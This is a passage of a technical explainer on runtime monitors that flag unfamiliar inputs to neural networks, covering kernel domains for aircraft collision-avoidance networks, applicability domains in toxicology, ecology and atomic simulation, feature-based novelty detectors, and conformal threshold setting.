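where xₖ is the input's value for parameter k, xᵢₖ is the example's value, and √vᵢₖ is the kernel's width along that parameter. The width comes from

vᵢₖ = (κ − λ) exp(−dᵢₖ / D) + λ, with κ = D² ln N

Here dᵢₖ is the gap between the example and its nearest neighbour along parameter k, D is the median distance from an example to its nearest neighbour, N is the number of examples, and λ is a tiny lower limit that keeps the arithmetic stable. With 622,110 examples, the widest possible kernel is about 3.7 times the median distance, which is wide enough to cover the gaps between neighbours. An example whose nearest neighbour is five median distances away along some parameter gets a width of only 0.3 median distances in that direction. A lone record therefore extends coverage very little beyond itself, which is a sensible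 precaution if it might be a recording error.

The kernels combine by the rule

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If an input has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 with two examples, the combined affinity is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. The result never exceeds 1 and doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

Under this rule, many weak affinities combine into a strong one. A hundred examples that each contribute 0.05 give a combined affinity of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994, even though the input is not close to any of them. With fixed widths, adding data therefore pushes the boundary outwards. In a test domain 10 units across, the farthest accepted point was 1.0 unit outside the true boundary with few examples and 3.4 units outside with many. When the widths shrank with the neighbour distances, this distance fell to 0.1 units.

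The correction in step 5 requires someone to supply points known to be outside the domain and a maximum affinity for them, such as 0.01. The software finds the excluded point with the highest affinity, picks the kernel that contributes most to it, multiplies that kernel's v values by a fixed factor below 1, and repeats until every excluded point's affinity is under the limit. With a factor of one half, each repetition squares the kernel's affinity at that point, so 0.6 becomes 0.36, then 0.13, 0.017 and 0.0003. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends. It guarantees a low affinity only at the supplied points, so an unsafe region that nobody listed may stay inside the domain.

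Christensen and colleagues used five invented domains to compare how well different scores separated points inside the domain from points outside it. The distance to the five nearest neighbours did almost exactly as well as the kernels. The kernel method's main advantages are the correction at excluded points and a fully repeatable calculation, which matters to a certification authority.

### Tests on collision avoidance

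Christensen and colleagues applied the method to two simplified versions of a future aircraft collision-avoidance system. One advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the other to turn left or right. In the vertical system's domain, which was already known, the other aircraft is at most 3,000 feet above or below, the pilot's aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,000 feet per minute, and the closest approach is at most 40 seconds away. The previous advice is a fourth parameter. The horizontal system has seven parameters, including distance, bearing and both aircraft's speeds.

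For each system, they computed a domain from recorded states and tested it on a million samples. Half the samples were spread evenly over the known ranges, extended by 10 per cent, and the other half were recorded states with random shifts. Precision was the share of accepted samples that were inside the known domain, and recall was the share of samples inside the known domain that the method accepted.

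| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Samples inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision at every threshold | Above 0.999 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at the lowest threshold | 0.633 | 0.655 |
| Recall at the chosen threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The precision is excellent, but the task was fairly easy. Each known domain is a box that can be described exactly by a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The result shows that the method rarely includes points outside the box, but it is not evidence that the method can trace a more complicated boundary.

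Recall was low because the recorded states do not cover large parts of the known domain. More records of the same kind would not have helped. When Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the vertical domain from random subsets of 5,000 states, recall at the lowest threshold was still 0.63.

Christensen and colleagues set the monitor's threshold by conformal calibration, which uses the calibration set to keep false alarms within a stated limit, here 10 per cent. Yet the monitor would have rejected 41 per cent of the vertical samples inside the known domain and 54 per cent of the horizontal ones. These rates can exceed the limit because it applies to inputs that occur as often as they did in the recordings, while the test samples also came from parts of the domain that no recorded flight had reached. An airline that began to fly new procedures could see far more alarms than the limit suggests.

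The thresholds were 0.992 and 0.986, so an affinity as high as 0.98 would have triggered an alarm in both systems. Affinity is therefore not a probability that the input is safe or even familiar.

In a further test, Christensen and colleagues created a gap in the vertical domain by excluding all states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach. They then counted how many held-out points from that gap each method wrongly accepted.

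| Method | Share of excluded points accepted |
|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernels, no excluded points supplied | 0.042 |
| Kernels, corrected at excluded points | 0.0055 |

The hull accepted more than half of the points because it stretches across the gap between the states on either side. The kernels accepted about one in 24, and the correction reduced this to about one in 180. The correction was also quite local, changing only 235 kernels in a run with 20,000 examples.

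### Dense data in an unsafe condition

The excluded region also shows that having plenty of data from a situation is not evidence that the situation is safe. The region contained 62,192 of the 622,110 recorded vertical states, about a tenth. In the main test, those states had kernels like any others. The method therefore treated two aircraft that were seconds from a possible collision as ordinary operating conditions, and the region became off-limits only because people decided to exclude it.

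The method never compares the collision-avoidance network's advice with the right advice. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain includes any unsafe conditions in the records and leaves out good conditions that the records lack. They present the computed domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, to be used alongside expert judgment. Someone still has to show by other means that the system is safe within the domain.

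The choice of coordinates can also cause errors. The horizontal system's bearing is an angle, so −180 and +180 degrees are the same direction, but the kernels treat them as far apart. The previous advice is a category with a code number, and the kernels treat the difference between two codes as a distance. The monitor therefore treats advice 4 as closer to advice 3 than to advice 1, whether or not the manoeuvres are similar.

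### Leverage in toxicity prediction

Scientists in several fields already compute a domain of use from training data. In toxicology, models predict how harmful a chemical is from descriptors, numbers such as its molecular weight. In its guidance on these models, the OECD (2007) says each should have an applicability domain, the range of chemical structures and responses in which the model "makes predictions with a given reliability".

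In the simplest case the domain is a range. If chemists know how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol act as narcotics, they can predict the effect of pentanol, whose molecular weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than any of the training chemicals and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain.

With several descriptors, a common measure is leverage, which grows with a chemical's distance from the centre of the training set. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which concerns a group of industrial chemicals, gives the formula

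h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row of descriptors for each training chemical, and x is the corresponding row for the new chemical. The matrix in the middle adjusts for how widely the training chemicals vary in each direction, so a given distance counts for less where they are more spread out. The customary cut-off is

h* = 3p/n

where n is the number of training chemicals and p is the number of descriptors plus one. Since the average leverage of the training chemicals is p/n, the cut-off is three times the average.

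The OECD illustrates this with a model of toxicity to fathead minnows, a fish, trained on 86 chemicals. Its cut-off of 0.07 matches a single descriptor, since 3 × 2/86 = 0.07, and puts the limit about 2.2 standard deviations from that descriptor's mean. Two of the eight new chemicals exceeded the cut-off, but so did six of the 86 training chemicals, so even a training chemical can be outside the model's domain.

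Leverage has the same weakness as the hull, because a chemical in an empty area near the centre of the training set gets a low value. The OECD also warns that a chemical with low leverage can still contain a toxic fragment that no training chemical had. Esters, for example, generally act on fish as mild narcotics, but adding a halogen atom at a particular position makes them far more toxic because they then react with large molecules in the body. Unless a descriptor captures that arrangement of atoms, no distance calculated from the descriptors will reveal the danger.

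Chemists have not settled on one method. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) compared several methods on the same datasets and found that the chosen thresholds considerably affected which chemicals counted as extrapolations. The PFAS model combines leverage with a range check on every descriptor. About 37 per cent of the thyroid models in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* had no defined domain.

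### Dissimilarity in spatial prediction

Ecologists use machine learning to fill in maps. They measure something, such as the number of plant species, at a limited number of sites and train a model to predict it elsewhere from climate and terrain. The model will produce a value for every square on the map, even for mountains when all the sites were in lowlands.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed computing an area of applicability to show where the model's predictions can be relied on. They first rescale each predictor by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the trained model. A difference in rainfall then counts for a lot if the model relies on rainfall, and for almost nothing if it doesn't. The dissimilarity index of a new location is

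DI = d / d̄

where d is the distance to the nearest training point and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training points. In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The new location differs more from its closest match than two training points typically differ from each other.

The cut-off comes from cross-validation, in which developers split the training data into groups, or folds, and predict each fold with a model trained on the others. Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for every training point in the same way, using only neighbours from other folds. In the 2020 version, the cut-off was the value that 95 per cent of training points do not exceed. They chose it after 972 simulated mapping tasks, because the average error inside the resulting area almost exactly matched the cross-validation error. According to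 *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, the version published in 2021 uses a different rule:

cut-off = 75th percentile + 1.5 × (75th percentile − 25th percentile)

If the middle half of the training points had indices from 0.1 to 0.2, the cut-off would be 0.35. This cut-off follows the usual rule for marking outliers on a box plot, which is often more lenient than the earlier rule. For a bell-shaped distribution, it would exclude about 0.3 per cent of training points instead of 5 per cent.

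An area of applicability therefore guarantees only that the error inside it is about as large as in cross-validation. That error may be large, and it depends on the folds. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, mapped plant species in South America from clustered survey sites. With random folds, the typical error was 24 species. Most test sites then had a training site nearby, unlike most of the continent. When the folds reproduced the distances between the survey sites and the places where the model had to predict, the error rose to 33. Spreading the folds farther apart also tends to raise the cut-off, since test points then lie farther from their nearest neighbours in other folds. If the area comes from one set of folds and the error from another, the map's guarantee will be wrong.

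The index uses only the nearest training point, so one isolated site can make a whole type of landscape look familiar. Meyer, Milà and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many training points lie within the cut-off distance. This brings back the neighbour count, but with a radius from cross-validation.

### The extrapolation grade in atomic simulation

Physicists who simulate materials need the energy of each arrangement of atoms and the forces on the atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers train a fast model on a limited number of them. Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, devised a score that detects when such a model is extrapolating. It applies to models that compute the energy as a weighted sum of m fixed functions of the atoms' positions:

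E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₘbₘ(x)

The method selects m training arrangements that are as different from each other as possible. Their function values form a square table A, with one row for each arrangement, and the selection makes the absolute value of its determinant as large as possible. For a new arrangement x, the calculation is

(C₁ … Cₘ) = (b₁(x) … bₘ(x)) A⁻¹

γ(x) = the largest |Cₖ|

The model's energy for a new arrangement x is a weighted sum of the energies of the selected arrangements, E(x) = C₁E(x₁) + … + CₘE(xₘ). The model is interpolating if no coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value. Otherwise it is extrapolating, and any error in a training energy with a coefficient above that limit grows in the prediction. Podryabinkin and Shapeev call the largest absolute value among the coefficients, γ, the extrapolation grade.

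They illustrate the method with a system that has a single coordinate, x, between −4 and 4. The model uses two functions, x² and x³, and the selected points are −4 and 4. The formulas then give these values, including one for a point outside the interval:

| x | Extrapolation grade | Model's energy | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 16.02 | 16.02 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 25.04 | 25.00 |

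The grade is lowest where the model's error is largest, near the middle, where the true energy has a bump that no combination of x² and x³ can reproduce. The grade is unaffected by this bump because it depends only on the positions of the points. At x = 5 the model is extrapolating but happens to be right.

The grade worked much better in realistic simulations. For lithium at 300 kelvin, Podryabinkin and Shapeev found that 95 per cent of the force errors were between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade, in electronvolts per ångström. That range is narrow enough to predict the error's order of magnitude from the grade. They also showed that these models can fail badly outside their training data. A model trained on solid lithium had a typical force error of 0.016 on the solid and 12.1 on the liquid. Adding liquid arrangements to the training set cut the error on the liquid to 0.062 but almost doubled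 the error on the solid, to 0.030.

The theoretical cut-off is 1, and *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) still defines extrapolation this way. In practice, slight extrapolation does little harm. When Podryabinkin and Shapeev raised the cut-off from 1 to 2, the simulation needed 873 quantum calculations instead of 3,712, with nearly the same accuracy. At 11 it needed 397, but the largest force error more than doubled. They recommend a value between 2 and 11. *The MLIP package* (Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues, 2020) uses two cut-offs. The software saves the arrangement for later training above about 2 and stops the simulation above about 10.

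### How the three practices differ

The three scores measure distance from different things, and this determines whether they can detect a gap inside the training data.

| | Toxicity prediction | Spatial prediction | Atomic simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from | Centre of the training set | Nearest training point | A set of extreme training points |
| Customary cut-off | 3p/n | 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range | 1 in theory, about 2 and 10 in use |
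| Detects an interior gap | No | Yes | Not reliably |

All three scores take some account of the model. Leverage uses only the model's own descriptors, the dissimilarity index weights each predictor by its importance, and the extrapolation grade uses the functions from which the model computes its answer. The kernel method, by contrast, would give two different networks the same domain if they had the same records. Taking account of the model also eases the problem of scale. *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models* (2022) notes that multiplying one of the model's functions by a constant leaves the extrapolation grade unchanged, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a metre against a metre per second.

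The response to an alarm also differs. A mapmaker can leave part of the map blank, and a toxicologist can test the chemical in a laboratory. The physicist has the best option, because the software can run the quantum calculation, add the result to the training set and continue. In one lithium simulation at the melting temperature, a model with a fixed training set broke down after about 15 picoseconds on average. With the grade as a monitor, the simulation ran for 0.5 microseconds without failing, over 30,000 times as long, and needed only about 50 extra calculations. A false alarm there wastes some computing time. The monitor on a landing aircraft has no correct answer to use instead, so it cannot be as strict.

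## Novelty detectors built from the model's internal features

The distances in collision avoidance, toxicology and ecology compare short lists of meaningful numbers. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the distance between two such lists is a poor guide to whether the images show the same thing. Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel reverses every pixel, the largest change possible, but a person would not notice the difference. Adding a distant pedestrian to a picture of an empty road may change less than 1 per cent of the pixels, so the distance between the pictures with and without the pedestrian can be smaller than the distance between pictures of the empty road at noon and at dusk.

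Text has the same problem. "The runway is clear" and "The runway is not clear" differ by one word, while "No obstacles ahead" shares no words with the first but can mean the same thing.

A neural network turns its input, layer by layer, into numbers better suited to its task. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then applies a simple function to the result, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The values a layer produces for an input are that input's features. Most of the detectors below use features from the last layer before the output, which has 512 neurons in one widely used small network and 1,024 in a larger one.

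Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) state in *Outside the Box* that these detectors rely on the assumption that, near the network's output, inputs produce similar features if they belong to the same class and different features if they don't. Training encourages this because the last step has to separate the classes. But training does not encourage the network to preserve other differences, so two inputs that differ in ways that don't matter for the training task can end up with nearly the same features, and a detector that uses only those features cannot tell them apart.

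The simplest alternatives use the network's output and store no description of the training data. The confidence score is the largest probability that the network gives to any class. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw class outputs. With two classes, raw outputs of 12 and 2 give a confidence of 0.99995, and so do outputs of 5 and −5, because the probabilities depend only on the difference. The energy scores for these two cases are about 12 and 5 (some definitions reverse the sign). The training data affect both kinds of score only through the network's weights, though developers may also use data to set the threshold.

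### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, condensed the training set into a few statistics. Once the network is trained, developers run the training images through it again. They store the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far features spread around their class means and which features vary together. For a live input with features f(x), the monitor computes

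d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

for every class and takes the smallest value as the score. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is close to the toxicologists' leverage, but it has a centre for each class instead of one for the whole training set.

The covariance matrix matters when features are correlated. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within a class, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean on each feature, and both are within a per-feature limit of three standard deviations. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second distance is much larger because, in this class, one feature is almost never well above its mean while the other is well below.

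The stored description is compact. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 features it comes to about two million numbers, however many training images there are.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs. They set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images. The confidence score rejected 32 per cent of the house numbers, and the basic Mahalanobis distance rejected 55 per cent. The Mahalanobis figure rose to 96 per cent when they slightly altered each input to bring it closer to its nearest class and combined the distances from several layers.

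The formula works best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread as every other class. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that many networks are far from meeting this condition. They traced much of the problem to the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values). In one accurate image classifier, the length varied far more between and within classes than the formula allows for. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Black or other single-colour images often produce short vectors, so a detector could accept one as normal.

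Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. For that classifier, this reduced the share of out-of-distribution images that the detector accepted from 58 to 31 per cent on one carefully cleaned test set. The original detector accepted at least a tenth of the images in ten of 17 tests with artificial noise and blank images, while the corrected detector did so in none. The correction worsened detection for only three of 44 networks, two of which were trained with a recipe that already kept the vector lengths steady.

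### Distance to individual training examples

A monitor can avoid assumptions about how the training features are distributed by storing all of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) store the feature vector of every training image, scaled to length 1. At runtime, the monitor scales the live input's feature vector in the same way and uses its distance to the k-th closest stored vector as the score. They chose k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 images.

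The developers also have to choose the distance above which an input counts as novel. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a simple method, in which they compute the same distance for every item in the reference set and set the threshold so that a chosen share of those items exceed it.

Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on their network's features and found that they were not normally distributed in any class. On that network, with the threshold again set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 29 per cent of out-of-distribution images, while the detector using Mahalanobis distance without the length correction accepted 38 per cent.

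The drawback is storage, which grows with the training set. Storing 512 features for each of 50,000 images already takes 25.6 million numbers. Search time is less of an obstacle, since current software can find approximate neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds.

If a rare class has only 30 training images and k is 50, at least 20 of the 50 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. The score will then be high for every member of the rare class, even one that closely matches several training images. A smaller k would fix this, but it would also let a few mislabelled or corrupted training images make nearby inputs look normal. The ecologists' dissimilarity index is the extreme case, because it uses only the nearest point.

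### Stored on-off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded much less about each input, only whether each monitored neuron was on (above zero) or off. Five neurons with the values 0.7, 0, 2.1, 0.2 and 0 give the pattern 10110. For each class, the monitor stores every pattern that correctly classified training images of that class produced. At runtime, it checks whether the new input's pattern is in the set for the class the network chose.

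Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns within a permitted Hamming distance of a stored pattern. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. The accepted set grows quickly as the permitted distance increases. With 21 neurons there are about 2.1 million possible patterns, and a single stored pattern with a permitted distance of 3 covers 1,562 of them.

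The best-known result comes from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, who built a monitor for a network that classified German traffic signs. The monitor covered only the stop sign and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. They tested it on validation images with no deliberate shift from the training data.

| Permitted Hamming distance | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were misclassifications |
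|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

At distance 3 the monitor raised no alarm on 95.42 per cent of the images, and more than half of its alarms were real errors. This was a striking result for such a crude summary of the network, but it may rest on very few images. All eight percentages fit a test set of 240 images, which would mean six real errors among eleven alarms at distance 3. One alarm more or less would then change the share of real errors by several percentage points.

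On-off patterns lose information because a neuron at 0.2 and one at 2.1 both count as on. The original storage method also limited the monitor to about 200 neurons in practice. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) reports that building such a monitor for a layer of 84 neurons could exhaust 8 gigabytes of memory.

Later work addressed some of these problems. In their 2023 tutorial on monitoring perception, Cheng and colleagues describe a version that uses two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of values instead of two. Another version, by Olber and colleagues, stores the patterns as plain arrays so that a graphics processor can compare a live pattern with all of them in parallel. It also extends the method to the earlier, convolutional layers of an image network.

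### Boxes around feature values

Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that records, for each class, the lowest and highest value of every neuron over the correctly classified training images. Each neuron then has its own range limit, like the drone's height and speed, and together these limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a live input if its features lie inside a box belonging to the predicted class.

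An example from Wu and colleagues shows how this works with two features. Five training inputs of one class form two groups. One group consists of (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the other of (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 on the first feature and from 0.2 to 1.0 on the second. But the group of three is in the upper left and the pair is in the lower right, with nothing between them. Separate boxes around the two groups are much tighter:

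- upper left: 0.1 to 0.2 on the first feature, 0.5 to 1.0 on the second
- lower right: 0.6 to 1.0 on the first feature, 0.2 to 0.3 on the second

Developers can also widen every box by a small buffer. The next table applies the monitors to four invented live inputs. The last column uses a buffer of 0.1.

| Live features | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.15, 0.7) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
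| (0.5, 0.6) | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| (0.25, 0.6) | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| (0.05, 0.9) | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The second input is in the empty middle, and only the single box accepts it. The third is just outside the upper-left group but may well be an ordinary member of it, and the buffer lets it through.

A box monitor never rejects an input that developers used to build it, as long as the network has not changed. But new inputs can easily fall outside the box when there are many neurons, because a single out-of-range value raises an alarm. If a layer has 128 neurons, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaving its range on a normal input, about 12 per cent of normal inputs will raise an alarm.

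Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) found even higher rates in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They ran a box monitor and two other detectors on 79 test sets. In the tests with new kinds of object, the box monitor rejected between 61 and 79 per cent of the familiar images, and in some tests with snow, fog or rotation it rejected all of them. They concluded that the three detectors were no more accurate than a random one. The box monitor's results may be partly due to their reducing the features to two dimensions before drawing the boxes, which discards most of the detail.

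### How many boxes to draw

The number of boxes determines how much empty space the monitor accepts. Henzinger and colleagues group the training features with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. They start with one cluster and add more until doing so reduces the sum of squared distances to the centres by less than a chosen fraction, τ.

In the five-point example, going from one cluster to two reduces that sum by 80 per cent, and going from two to three reduces it by a further 50 per cent. The procedure stops at one box with τ = 0.9 and at two with τ = 0.6. With τ = 0.3, it continues until every point has its own cluster. The boxes then have no size, so without a buffer the monitor accepts only exact repeats of the training inputs.

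Wu and colleagues introduced clustering coverage to measure where a monitor falls between these extremes. For n training points, they divide each side of the single large box into n equal intervals, which splits the box into cells. Clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. It is different from the coverage of operating conditions, and a low value is not a defect. In the example, the two boxes touch seven of the 25 cells, so the coverage is 0.28. This overstates the accepted space, because a cell counts in full even if a box barely enters it. By area, the two small boxes fill only 12.5 per cent of the large one.

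To find out how τ affects detection, Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a network that recognises handwritten digits, covering ten digits, four layers and twelve values of τ. They tested the monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. At most settings the boxes were too loose and accepted many of the clothing pictures. Reducing τ cut these misses, and in most cases the monitors did not reject more real digits until τ was below about 0.1. For some digits τ made no difference. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing τ separately for each class and layer.

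There is also no rule for choosing the layer. The output layer worked best for the digit network, but the fourth layer from the end usually worked better for a network trained on clothing images.

### Small changes on a race track

A vehicle's camera records slightly different light from one hour to the next, whereas benchmark images come from a fixed collection. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested on-off and box monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a path from camera images. The training data were good enough for the network, but tiny changes in lighting produced features that the monitor had not stored, causing false alarms. Enlarging the stored set with validation images did not solve the problem.

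Cheng's solution allows for small changes while building the monitor:

1. Choose a layer, which can be the input itself, and an amount Δ by which every value there may change.
2. For each training image, calculate the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron could reach under any combination of such changes.
3. Build the monitor from these ranges instead of from single values. A box expands to contain both ends of each range. In an on-off pattern, a neuron whose range crosses the switching point may be either on or off.

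Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The ordinary monitor records 0.7. If a and b may each change by up to 0.05, the neuron can take any value from 0.55 to 0.85, and the robust monitor accepts that whole range.

This gives a guarantee that extends beyond the training images. An input cannot raise an alarm if every value at the chosen layer is within Δ of the value for some training image. The guarantee does not cover lighting changes that shift any of these values by more than Δ, and someone still has to choose Δ.

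On the track, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62 per cent of images. The robust version reduced this to 0.125 per cent and detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but only because they hardly ever raised an alarm. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary. Even the improved rate is high for a vehicle. At ten images a second, with false alarms spread evenly, it means one every 80 seconds, compared with one every 16 seconds for the ordinary monitor.

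### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons concentrate on distances and output scores, and the two largest covered here leave out activation patterns and boxes. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a variance term to the length-corrected Mahalanobis distance. A familiar input is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances to the class means vary a lot. An out-of-distribution input tends to be fairly far from all of them. An input therefore scores as more familiar when its distances have a high variance as well as a small minimum.

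The table shows the share of out-of-distribution images that each detector accepted when its threshold let through 95 per cent of familiar ones. The first two columns are averages over three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column is for a small network with ten classes.

| Detector | ImageNet, all five test sets | ImageNet, hardest test set | Ten classes |
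|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 66.4% | 83.2% | 51.3% |
| Energy | 70.2% | 86.0% | 39.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.1% | 88.7% | 45.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 62.9% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| Mahalanobis, length-corrected | 47.4% | 78.5% | 49.6% |
| MahaVar | 44.7% | 75.9% | 45.6% |

Detectors have clearly improved on ImageNet, but the best one still accepts almost half of the images it should reject, and three quarters of those that most resemble familiar classes. On the ten-class network, the energy score did better than every method in the table that stores a description of the training data. Kim and Yoon also tuned the weight of the variance term on a validation set that included out-of-distribution images, which a developer may not have.

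The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of detector. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the length-corrected distance accepted an average of 35 per cent of out-of-distribution images, with a range of 18 to 53 per cent. A published result for one network is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector will perform on another.

### Why retraining makes the monitor out of date

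All of these stored descriptions depend on one set of weights. Retraining on the same data from a different random starting point gives different features, and neuron 17 in the new network need not correspond to neuron 17 in the old one.

This can go wrong even when the new network gives exactly the same answers. Suppose the two neurons in the two-box example swap places, along with all their connections. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the training point that was at (0.1, 0.5) is now at (0.5, 0.1). The old monitor rejects three of the five training inputs it was built from and accepts the other two, each in the wrong box. Real retraining changes much more than the order of the neurons, and the old monitor may accept unfamiliar inputs as well as reject familiar ones.

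Rebuilding the detector restores the match, but the new detector may be better or worse than the old one. Sun and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same images with a different objective, which pulls together the features of each class. The nearest-neighbour detector then accepted 11 per cent of out-of-distribution images instead of 29. Müller and Hein tested two versions of a standard ImageNet network with the same architecture but different training objectives. A detector using the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance accepted 50 per cent of out-of-distribution images with one version and 96 per cent with the other. The threshold accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, so the second detector was useless. The two networks had similar accuracy, 81 and 79 per cent, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

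After each retraining, developers therefore have to run the reference set through the new network, recompute the stored description, set the threshold again and repeat the detection tests. The computation is usually quick. Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors in about 41 minutes on an ordinary computer. But it requires access to the reference set, which the people who maintain the monitor may not have.

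If retraining leaves the monitored layer and everything before it unchanged, the features stay the same and a stored mean or neighbour is still valid. Monitors that keep a separate description for each predicted class still need checking, because the network may now assign some inputs to a different class.

The reference set can also change while the network stays the same. Lee and colleagues show how to add a class to the Mahalanobis detector without retraining, by computing the new class's mean and updating the covariance. They also use the distances to classify inputs, so their system can assign inputs to the new class. If developers made the same update only in a monitor, the monitor would start accepting pictures of a class that the network cannot predict.

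## Setting the alarm threshold

A novelty detector gives each input a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the monitor raises an alarm. Developers usually start from a false-alarm budget and look for the lowest threshold that keeps to it. The method is the same for an image property, a distance between flight conditions or a distance between feature vectors, as long as higher scores mean less familiar inputs. (Kernel affinity runs the other way, so developers have to reverse the order.)

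### Why scores on the fitting data are too low

If developers set the threshold at the score that 1 per cent of training examples exceed, it will tend to be too low. They fitted the detector to those examples, so new inputs of the same kind tend to score higher. The problem is worst in a detector that scores an input by its distance to the nearest training example. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, so the threshold is zero and the monitor rejects every new input that isn't an exact copy of a training example.

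A box monitor has the same problem. If the lowest and highest values from 1,000 training images set the limits of a neuron's range, a new normal image's value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so its chance of falling outside the range is 2 in 1,001. That is about twice the chance assumed in the earlier example of 128 neurons, and it raises the share of normal images rejected from 12 to about 23 per cent, even though no training image raises an alarm.

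Leaving each example out of its own comparison helps with nearest neighbours, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for a neural network's features, because training has already fitted them to the training images. The general remedy is a calibration set. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) fit the score to one part of the normal data and compute scores on the other part. These held-out scores have the same distribution as the scores of new normal inputs. Developers also need to choose the layer and the number of neighbours without using the calibration set, because picking the setting that gives the lowest calibration scores brings the bias back.

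### The split-conformal threshold

Split-conformal calibration turns the held-out scores into a threshold with a guarantee:

1. Choose a false-alarm budget, ε.
2. Compute the scores of the n calibration examples and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a live input's score is above the threshold.

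The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose the calibration examples and a new normal input are independent draws from one distribution, and no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. It exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top n + 1 − k places, so

probability of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

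With 999 calibration examples and a budget of 1 per cent, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. Nine calibration scores lie above the threshold, so the new score would raise an alarm in ten of its 1,000 possible ranks. The probability of an alarm is therefore 10/1,000, which equals the budget.

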